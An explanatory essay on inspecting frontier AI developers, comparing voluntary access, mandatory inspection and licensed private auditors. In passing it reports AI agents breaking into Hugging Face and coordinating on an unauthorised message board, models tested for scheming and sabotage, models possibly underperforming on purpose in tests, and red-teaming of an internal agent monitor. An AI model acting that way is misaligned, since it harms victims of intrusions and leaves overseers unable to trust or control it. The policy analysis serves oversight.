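# Voluntary and mandatory inspection of AI developers

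## What inspecting an AI developer means

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each tests its own models and, when it releases a new one, often publishes some of the results in a report called a system card. Inspection is any examination of a developer's models, records or practices by people outside the company. It is voluntary if the developer can legally refuse, limit or end it, and mandatory if a law requires it or empowers an authority to carry it out.

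Interest in outside inspection stems from two weaknesses of self-testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that a developer's staff cannot foresee every risk, especially when members of a close-knit team persuade each other to dismiss their doubts. They add that the company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell also wants to sell it quickly.

To build a model, a developer first runs thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, during this training run. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and the developer adds filters and monitoring. Staff may use the model internally before any customer sees it.

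### The main inspectors

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce, a research nonprofit, examines how AI systems behave and how well developers test them. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology.

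Two of the main inspectors are government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models in fields including cyber security, biology and chemistry, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office of NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact with the government for testing.

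Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. The field also depends on developers for more than fees. Donations fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them.

### What there is to inspect

A finished model is the easiest thing to examine. At a minimum, the inspector needs black-box access, which means sending the model prompts and reading its answers, as any customer can. With white-box access, the inspector can also study the weights and the activity inside the model. Grey-box access covers the arrangements in between. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt these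 terms.

Querying the commercial product shows an inspector only part of what a model can do. If the product refuses to help with a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal works, but very little about what the model could do without it. For this reason, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST reported in May 2026. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. An inspector may also want to fine-tune the model (train it a little further on a particular task) to test the limits of its abilities. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release.

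Inspecting a training run requires more access, because the inspector has to follow the model while it is still changing. The inspector needs checkpoints, training data, source code, and records of what the model did in training and how staff responded. Checkpoints let an inspector see whether a bad tendency grew or faded during training. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a similar comparison, in which Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage and compared it with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Someone with only public access may not know that a training run is under way, and cannot test a system that the developer uses only internally. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before any public release.

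Internal safety practices include how a company monitors its own AI agents, who can delay a release, and how it protects its model weights from theft. An outsider can read the published policy, but an inspector needs internal documents, system logs and conversations with staff to learn whether anyone follows it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." She also wanted inspectors to see the company's internal messages. Inspectors can also attack the safeguards directly. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR lists a similar exercise at OpenAI that October. This kind of work does not have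 to wait for a product launch. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues for assessing a whole company at intervals, on the ground that this reveals more about misaligned models than checking one model on the day it goes public.

After an incident, an inspector uses the evidence left behind to reconstruct what happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to understand why the agents had behaved as they did (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the material at about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), plus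 some 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. The transcripts included the agents' chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Hugging Face had its own view of the break-in, but OpenAI held these notes. The investigators needed AI models to read all the material, spent roughly $400,000 on them, and had to ask OpenAI several times to raise the limit on how much text they could process.

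Brundage and colleagues expect public information to become a poorer guide over time. Developers already withhold some details about weapons risks because criminals could use them. More capable models may also learn to perform badly on purpose during a test, and a tester who sees only the answers would have trouble telling that from a real lack of ability.

### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. After its first year, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) described one type in which people such as novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of an AI model, and researchers measure whether the model improves their performance. The institute said that its tests are not safety certificates and that it never endorses a model as safe.

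An audit checks whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard. Suppose a company promises in its safety policy that a monitoring system reviews every action of its internal agents. An auditor would sample the agents' logs, check whether the monitor had reviewed them, and ask the staff on duty what they did when it raised an alarm. The auditor would then judge whether the company had done what it promised.

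Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to organisations as well as models, and use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run. An audit, as they define it, draws on both and always uses non-public information. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level corresponds to the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

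Commentators often confuse testing a model with auditing it, and METR has objected to this. OpenAI gave the team that became METR early access to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but METR said it had audited neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that those findings would affect the decision to release. The team also could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the final version, which was more capable than the versions it tested.

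Evaluations have limits even with good access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to know whether a result holds outside the test setting. An audit has the same problem when the claim being audited depends on an evaluation.

### From a pledge to a public inspector

The loosest arrangement is a company's own pledge, because the company decides what the pledge covers and can change its mind. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio. Taken literally, this means employee-level access, which is roughly what the developer's own risk-assessment staff have. It would suit an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for a period with access to its systems and people.

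A contract with an evaluator puts the terms in writing, so each side can hold the other to them. The developer still chooses whether to sign, and outsiders rarely see the terms. OpenAI signed agreements of this kind in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm whose researchers will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. CAISI, which is part of the government, also tests models under agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. Whether a company can refuse an inspection is therefore a separate question from whether the inspector is public or private.

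In a joint accord, several companies make the same promise. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (the owner of xAI's models) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed one at the White House in September 2026. Among other steps, they agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. NPR described these steps as voluntary. A company that abandons such an accord breaks no law, though it may embarrass itself in front of its rivals and the government.

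A law can make inspection mandatory by requiring developers to hire a private outside auditor, much as listed companies must hire accountants to check their books. The government may license the auditors and withdraw the licence of a bad one. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. A law can also require something closer to embedded evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill that one Democrat and one Republican introduced in the US House of Representatives, would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers.

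In the strongest form of inspection, a public inspector can enter the premises, demand documents and question staff without the company's agreement, and can fine the company or stop its work if it refuses. If a company refuses access to a private auditor, the auditor can only record the refusal or resign.

### OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on May 22, 2023 by Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, sketched a path from the loosest of these arrangements to the strongest. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work. They thought that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations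 of the day. Because they saw a possibility of existential risk (human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects), they argued that governments and companies could not wait for harm before acting.

They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by joining a project that major governments set up, or by agreeing to cap how fast AI capability grows each year. They called making a superintelligence safe an open question that researchers needed to answer. They also thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

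The new authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a developer deployed a system, and set how securely the developer had to guard it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought tracking computing power and energy use could make this workable, presumably because a very large training run is hard to hide.

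Companies could start by voluntarily implementing parts of what the international authority might one day require, as practice for mandatory inspection. Individual countries could then implement those requirements, and the international authority would come last.

Three OpenAI co-founders also proposed two limits. They said the agency should focus on reducing existential risk and leave other issues, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries. They also said companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without burdens such as licences or audits. OpenAI judged the risks of 2023's systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, and the co-founders feared that applying the same rules to these systems would distract from the far more powerful ones to come. They wanted the public to decide democratically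 on the bounds within which AI systems operate, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever set no date for their plan to move from voluntary action by companies to action by countries, and they named no event that would trigger the move. They gave no figure for the threshold. They also did not say what should happen if a company refused to take the voluntary step or took it and later changed its mind, who would choose the inspectors, or who could read the inspectors' reports.

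Those gaps matter more now that outsiders work inside the companies. A developer might not keep a promise of access when an inspection threatens to delay a profitable model. If the developer controls the documents, the schedule and the right to publish, an inspector's silence may not be evidence that the inspector found no problems. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asks what happens when an evaluator finds a problem, because she thinks testing alone cannot change what a company does. Broadband Breakfast also asks who should license and pay auditors, and whether one set of rules can cover both catastrophes and everyday harms.

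## The arguments for consent, for compulsion and for a mix

OpenAI's co-founders did not say in 2023 what should happen when a company refuses an inspection. By late 2026 there were three main answers. Some people would require the developer's consent for inspections, at least while inspectors are still learning what to look for. Others want a law requiring developers to let inspectors in. A third group wants the state to set the safety goal and require developers to hire a licensed private auditor.

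Several people hold more than one of these views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to accept inspectors now and Congress to require them later. President Trump comes closest to treating consent as enough. Much of the disagreement is about how long the public can rely on consent alone.

### The case for consent

1. Nobody yet knows how to inspect an AI developer well.
2. While methods are immature, people improve them faster by trying and revising them than by following fixed rules.
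3. A developer shows more to an inspector it trusts than to one it is forced to admit.
4. Companies can agree to an inspection within weeks, but a law can take years.
5. Voluntary inspection therefore makes AI safer sooner than a mandate would.

The argument from immature methods comes mainly from Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), which he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He compared AI with nuclear power, where the US regulator estimates the probability of each of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core. Someone assessing whether an AI model could help make chemical or biological weapons has no such list. They would need to know which steps of production the model makes easier, how much it helps each type of attacker, and whether an attacker could steal the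 weights or train the safeguards away.

When Karnofsky wrote, no AI systems clearly posed these risks, so there were no incidents or statistics to study. He thought that good answers might come only after such systems existed, and that a mature discipline could take decades to develop. He was unconvinced that AI should be either halted or left unregulated until then.

Karnofsky suggested that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and revising it. His main example was the if-then commitment, a company's promise to apply certain protections if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Google DeepMind described its first set of these commitments, from 2024, as exploratory. Karnofsky asked critics to worry less about the rigour of these documents and more about how often companies revised them and whether companies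 resolved the open questions listed in them. He thought even "premature pressure to follow voluntary safety standards" could do harm.

Karnofsky was writing about companies managing their own risks, but his argument also applies to inspection, because inspectors depend on the same immature tests and standards. Part of his argument is now out of date, because the attack on Hugging Face provided the evidence he lacked for at least one kind of loss of control. The difficulty he described with weapons remains, since nobody wants to wait for an attack to get the evidence.

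The claim about trust is harder to attribute to anyone, but it is plausible. A company that expects an inspector to punish it has reason to hand over only what the law demands. A trusted inspector might see a half-trained model or hear an engineer admit to doubts. Developers already agree to give CAISI, the US testing office, models with their safeguards removed. But trust does not remove a company's interest in keeping secrets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had given embedded evaluators less access than they promised, to protect their intellectual property.

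Amodei makes the case for speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he likens political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He also warns in the essay, as quoted in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026), that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act. Voluntary arrangements have moved faster. In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with them.

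### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Amodei's promise was part of a larger plan. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar motives and more ability could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though his case for slowing down does not depend on the exact figure.

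He saw little value in the 2023 calls for a pause, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying them for signs of danger was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two would be useful, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

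A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. If several companies promise to slow down together, each needs more than its competitors' word that they are doing so. Amodei therefore made embedded evaluators the first of his three steps and called them the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

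Amodei argued for both compulsion and voluntary action. He called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier developers. In the meantime, he wanted companies to set standards together because "passing laws can take time," as he wrote in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Trump's defence of self-policing

Trump's reasons for favoring self-regulation have little to do with how mature the tests are. "They're going to police themselves," he said after the executives signed their accord at the White House, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). Earlier that day, he had promised never to stifle the technology, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. The Journal's *After a packed-out White House lunch, Trump and tech bosses agree* quotes him as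 saying, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation.

Together, his remarks make a reasonable argument that the country gains a great deal from fast progress, that mandates slow it down, and that criminal law already covers serious wrongdoing. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, whereas an inspector is meant to find the problem beforehand. The signatories themselves did not rule out a mandate. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

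Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agrees with Trump that AI companies do not operate in a legal vacuum, but she draws the opposite conclusion. In *Slippery slop*, she lists product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and wants enforcers to hold executives accountable under them immediately. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. Amodei and Mowshowitz both reject the idea that lawsuits alone can make AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks liability by itself does not give companies the right incentives.

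### Can consent last?

A developer has most reason to withdraw its consent when an evaluator has found something that would delay a valuable model, which is also when inspection matters most. A promise is a credible commitment if the person who makes it will still have reason to keep it when they are tempted to break it. A pledge to admit evaluators is not enough by itself, because the company can break it without breaking a law. Khan gives the example of Meta, which from about 2018 set up bodies to oversee its own behaviour. In her view these "seemed more intended to forestall government scrutiny", and jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

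Amodei (2026) answers that competition can also reward good behaviour. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, describes how this "Race to the Top" works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, a developer that throws out its evaluators will lose staff and customers.

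Companies that make promises jointly face some pressure from their rivals. Elon Musk said that in the White House accord the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework", which he thought much better than each company grading its own.

These pressures are strongest when a practice is cheap and easy to see. Job candidates can find out whether a company has embedded evaluators much more easily than they can learn that it has stopped showing those evaluators its most worrying results. Amodei also concedes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In a line that Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The remaining argument for consent is that it can start inspections before a law requires them, which is a more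 modest claim than Trump's and easier to defend.

### The case for compulsion

1. The developers most in need of inspection can decline it.
2. Competition punishes a developer that accepts delay when its rivals do not.
3. A developer that chooses its inspector can shape what the inspector finds.
4. People outside the company bear much of the risk, so they should have a say in how much risk it takes.
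5. Inspection therefore has to be a legal duty that applies to every frontier developer.

A careless company has more to lose from an inspection than a careful one, so inspecting the companies that volunteer may reveal little to the public about those that do not. This matters more for catastrophic risk (mass death or comparable damage) than for ordinary product safety. If nine developers accept inspection and the tenth releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the nine inspections have not protected anyone from it. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei made a similar point in November, when he welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

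One argument for compulsion is that competition can lead even careful developers to skip evaluations. Suppose two developers finish similar models in the same week, and a proper evaluation takes 20 business days. If both wait, neither loses much, but if only one waits, the other has the market to itself for a month. Both might prefer that everyone waits, yet each will release at once if it expects the other to do so. A law requiring both to complete the evaluation before release removes the problem, because neither can gain by skipping it.

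In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's description of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, but asks why the companies in the race should police it. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, recalls that hundreds of people, including Musk, called for a pause in 2023 and that the race continued anyway.

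Amodei wants legislation to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. It has also delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, from November to January, which is a considerable sacrifice for a company in a race. But the shorter waiting period is what one would expect if a company can accept less delay alone than under a rule that also binds its competitors.

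Competition law is also an obstacle to solving this by agreement, because it restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some ways of coordinating on pace are legally difficult and need government support. Khan objects to giving the companies an antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate. The companies would not need an exemption if the government set the rule itself.

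Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, asks how companies would select their embedded evaluators. The choice matters even if no one is corrupt. A developer can prefer evaluators who study questions it expects to do well on, give them a narrow task, or decline to renew the contract of one who causes trouble. Evaluators know this and may soften their reports without being asked. Ramos has the same worry about an oversight body that Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, and his team have been developing as a partnership between government and industry. She thinks AI companies would have too much influence over how it is run and financed. In her view, companies that profit from AI "should not be the only actors assessing the risks".

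### OpenAI's call for a binding law

OpenAI has also argued for compulsion. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI's growing role in its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, but only for the handful of well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems. He conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks and said that democratically accountable standards should replace this private governance.

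Lehane still supported voluntary steps. He wanted developers to agree immediately on standards that would complement a federal law, starting with how they monitor their models. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree that voluntary standards should come first and a law second, which is close to the order OpenAI's founders sketched in 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic have differed on what should follow a failed test. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluations before release but said that regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy a model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). A week later Amodei said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails, and compared AI models to aeroplanes. Anthropic's November proposals would also let the government block training in some circumstances.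 OpenAI moved some way in this direction in September, when Lehane wrote an article asking governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. The difference matters because, if the government cannot act on a failed test, a mandatory test can inform the public of a danger without preventing it.

Critics on the right suspect that such laws would mainly burden the industry or protect its leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Amodei replied that many people in Silicon Valley expect any regulation to slow technology and end in regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. People elsewhere often see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views too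 simple and said that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains.

Some legislators think inspection is not enough. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mandatory inspection would allow frontier development to continue under supervision, which they do not accept for the most powerful systems.

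### Could a mandate freeze bad tests into law?

Karnofsky warned that premature regulation "could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress". Suppose, for example, that in 2023 Congress had required developers to have each finished model tested before public release. That would have seemed sensible, since most of the discussion then was about what chatbots might tell the public. But it would not have covered models used only within the company, or misconduct by agents during an evaluation, which is how the Hugging Face attack happened. Developers might also have spent their safety budgets on passing the legal test.

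For years Anthropic asked for risk assessments of commercially released models, but in November 2026 Amodei asked for them on internal training and internal use as well. A law that matched the earlier request would already look too narrow to the company.

A legal duty can also become a formality. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its own safety policy alongside it. He worries that a company could game a required risk report, and that required tests and audits might not constrain it either.

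The usual reply is that a law can require inspection without specifying how it is done. Congress could, for instance, require every frontier developer to admit a qualified inspector and let an agency revise the tests each year. Lehane wants rules that "can evolve as the technology does" and says that making state laws consistent need not freeze them. He also thinks the greater risk now is waiting too long. Amodei would make federal law a minimum and let states go further, so a state could make up for a weak national test without waiting for Congress.

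Mandatory inspection can avoid locking in poor tests, but only if the agency in charge has staff who understand frontier models and is free to revise the tests. A weak agency could leave an outdated test in place for years. Even then, developers would have to let inspectors in, which a purely voluntary scheme would not require.

Trump's worry about China is a separate objection. Inspection could slow American companies enough that they lose their lead, and American law cannot make a Chinese developer accept an inspector. In response, Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so that American companies can be careful without falling behind. His case for mandatory inspection therefore depends partly on export controls, which may or may not hold China back for long enough.

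### The case for licensed private auditors

1. Legislatures can say what result they want, but they struggle to write technical rules for AI and to keep them current.
2. If industry writes the rules, private companies make choices about risk that belong to the public.
3. A government can set the result and leave the methods to private specialists whom it licenses.
4. Competition gives these specialists a reason to develop better ways of inspecting AI.
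5. Governments should therefore require developers to buy inspection from competing licensed bodies.

The theory behind this is called regulatory markets. The most detailed account is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The law journal *Jurimetrics* published a later version in 2026. Hadfield and Clark see two faults in the existing options. Ordinary regulation has a technical deficit, because statutes and court rulings are poor tools for controlling systems whose behaviour even their designers cannot fully predict. Industry standards have a democratic deficit, because deciding how much safety to trade for innovation is a question of values, and voters cannot remove the members of a standards committee.

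Under their scheme, the government first chooses an outcome that private regulators must achieve. It can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Organisations that want to become regulators apply for a licence and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several of them, and every company in the field that builds or uses AI must buy the services of one. The government keeps auditing the regulators and can take a licence away.

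A private regulator could write rules, check compliance and impose penalties, as a public agency does. Hadfield and Clark hope that it would also invent new tools. They imagine a private banking regulator that builds its own AI models and requires banks to let it sample transactions automatically. They doubt that governments would build such tools. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, and one country could recognise tests that a regulator carried out in another, so developers would not have to repeat the same inspection.

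Unlike the auditors described earlier, these bodies would write detailed rules as well as check compliance with them. The scheme is closer to compulsion than its name suggests, because a company must have a regulator, even though it may choose which one.

Andrew Freedman's nonprofit Fathom has since promoted a version of the idea that it calls independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI systems with a government's approval. In 2025 it backed a California bill, SB 813, that originally made certification voluntary and gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That may appeal to legislators who want companies to take part without forcing them, but the protection conflicts with Amodei's view that complying with AI rules should never shield a company from liability. According to Lehane, the version that the legislature passed in 2026 would set up a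 process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI endorsed that version but would prefer a national system.

Amodei's November proposals also have a mixed element, because either government agencies or licensed third parties could carry out the mandatory tests.

### Would competing auditors be lenient?

If developers can choose among several auditors, they may choose the most lenient, and auditors may compete by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield anticipated this problem in their first paper on the idea, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They propose that the government set the same public goal for all private regulators, and that a regulator that misses it can lose its licence. Regulators would compete on price, convenience and technique, but not on how far they achieve the goal, much as garages do when the government sets the standard for a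 roadworthy car.

How well this works depends on whether the government can tell when an auditor has been lenient. An auditor that cares only about money will be lenient when the extra profit from leniency is greater than the value of its licence multiplied by the chance that the government notices and withdraws it. If the licence is worth $50 million and the chance of losing it is 5 percent, leniency has an expected cost of $2.5 million, and keeping one large developer as a client could easily be worth more.

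For many uses of AI, the government can make *p* high by counting car accidents or fraudulent payments and comparing the companies that each private regulator oversees. But catastrophes are rare, so an auditor could approve dangerous practices for ten years with nothing going wrong, and its record would look the same as a strict auditor's. To catch the lax auditor, the government would have to repeat some of the inspections. That requires technical staff, and the shortage of such staff was a reason for using private auditors.

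The small number of frontier developers strengthens auditors' incentive to be lenient. If a law covers only a handful of companies, as Lehane wants, an auditor that offends one of them may lose a large part of its income. A government could remove much of this incentive by assigning auditors to developers instead of letting the developers choose, but that would also remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark expect to produce better methods. They acknowledge that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance, and catastrophic risk from a few very large companies looks like one of the harder cases.

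### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much danger to accept for faster medical progress. But many of the arguments' premises are claims about how companies, inspectors and governments behave, which evidence can support or weaken.

- Do developers keep their promises of access when an inspection threatens to delay a valuable model? Promises kept when they cost little say almost nothing about this.
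- Which developers decline inspection or accept only a limited form of it? If the refusals come mainly from companies with weak safety practices, volunteers are a poor guide to the industry.
- Do inspectors learn more from a company that trusts them than from one that has to answer? The best comparison would be between what voluntary evaluators have seen and what public authorities have obtained with legal powers.
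- Do companies change their plans because of what inspectors find? An inspector with excellent access may still make little difference if the developer can ignore the result or keep it private.
- How quickly do tests go out of date, and how quickly do public bodies replace them? A law with a poor test does less harm if an agency can correct it in months.
- In industries where companies pay private inspectors, have governments caught lenient ones before a disaster or only afterwards?
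- How long does it take to pass a law on frontier AI? Bills have largely stalled in Congress, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders have joined calls for legislation. The sooner a law can pass, the weaker the argument for relying on consent in the meantime.

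## Whether companies keep promises to be inspected

Judging the promises that companies have made since 2023 requires asking both whether the company kept each one and how hard it was to keep.

### When a company has reason to keep its word

An invented example shows what makes a promise a credible commitment. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until an outside evaluator has finished testing it. The evaluator needs more time, and the delay would cost the developer $40 million. If the developer waits, it keeps the trust of customers and officials, which is worth $10 million a year starting next year. If it releases the model anyway, it permanently loses that trust and the $10 million a year.

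Income in the future is worth less than income today. Economists express this with a discount factor, *d*, which is a number between 0 and 1. Ten next year is worth 10*d* today, ten the year after is worth 10*d*², and so on. These amounts add up to 10*d*/(1 − *d*), so the developer keeps its word only if

10*d*/(1 − *d*) > 40

which works out to *d* > 0.8. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 values future trust at 90, so it waits. At 0.7, trust is worth only about 23, and the developer releases the model.

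The discount factor falls if the developer is impatient, but also if it doubts that it will survive to benefit from the later years. If its executives believe that the next two years will decide who dominates the industry, they will care little about being trusted in ten years. The example also favors keeping the promise by assuming only one costly delay. If a delay of this size occurred every year, the developer would gain 10 and lose 40 each year, and no discount factor would make keeping the promise worthwhile.

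Now suppose a law fines the developer 30 for breaking its promise. Releasing early still saves 40, so the net gain is 10. The developer keeps its word if 10*d*/(1 − *d*) exceeds 10, which means *d* must be above 0.5. The fine is smaller than the cost of waiting, but it changes the decision for every developer with a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.8.

Where no law imposes a fine, other losses can deter a company from breaking its promise. The damage to its reputation may be so bad that customers cancel orders. Investors may sell their shares, or sue if the company told them that outsiders were checking its models. An evaluator with a contract can also sue the company. Staff may leave, and Amodei's account of how Anthropic recruits suggests that rivals would be glad to hire them.

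A developer suffers these losses only if someone notices the broken promise. If outsiders notice only half of all broken promises, its expected loss of trust halves, and without a fine the developer needs a discount factor of about 0.89 to keep its word.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough account of what the companies promised and did.

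The first commitment came closest to a promise of inspection. The companies said they would do internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to learn what harm it could do. The tests were to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, autonomy and risks to society. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. They meant to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

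The White House gave companies a lot of leeway by never saying how much external red-teaming would be enough. The July version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4, so a company slightly behind its rivals could have kept releasing models without having to test them. In September the administration changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

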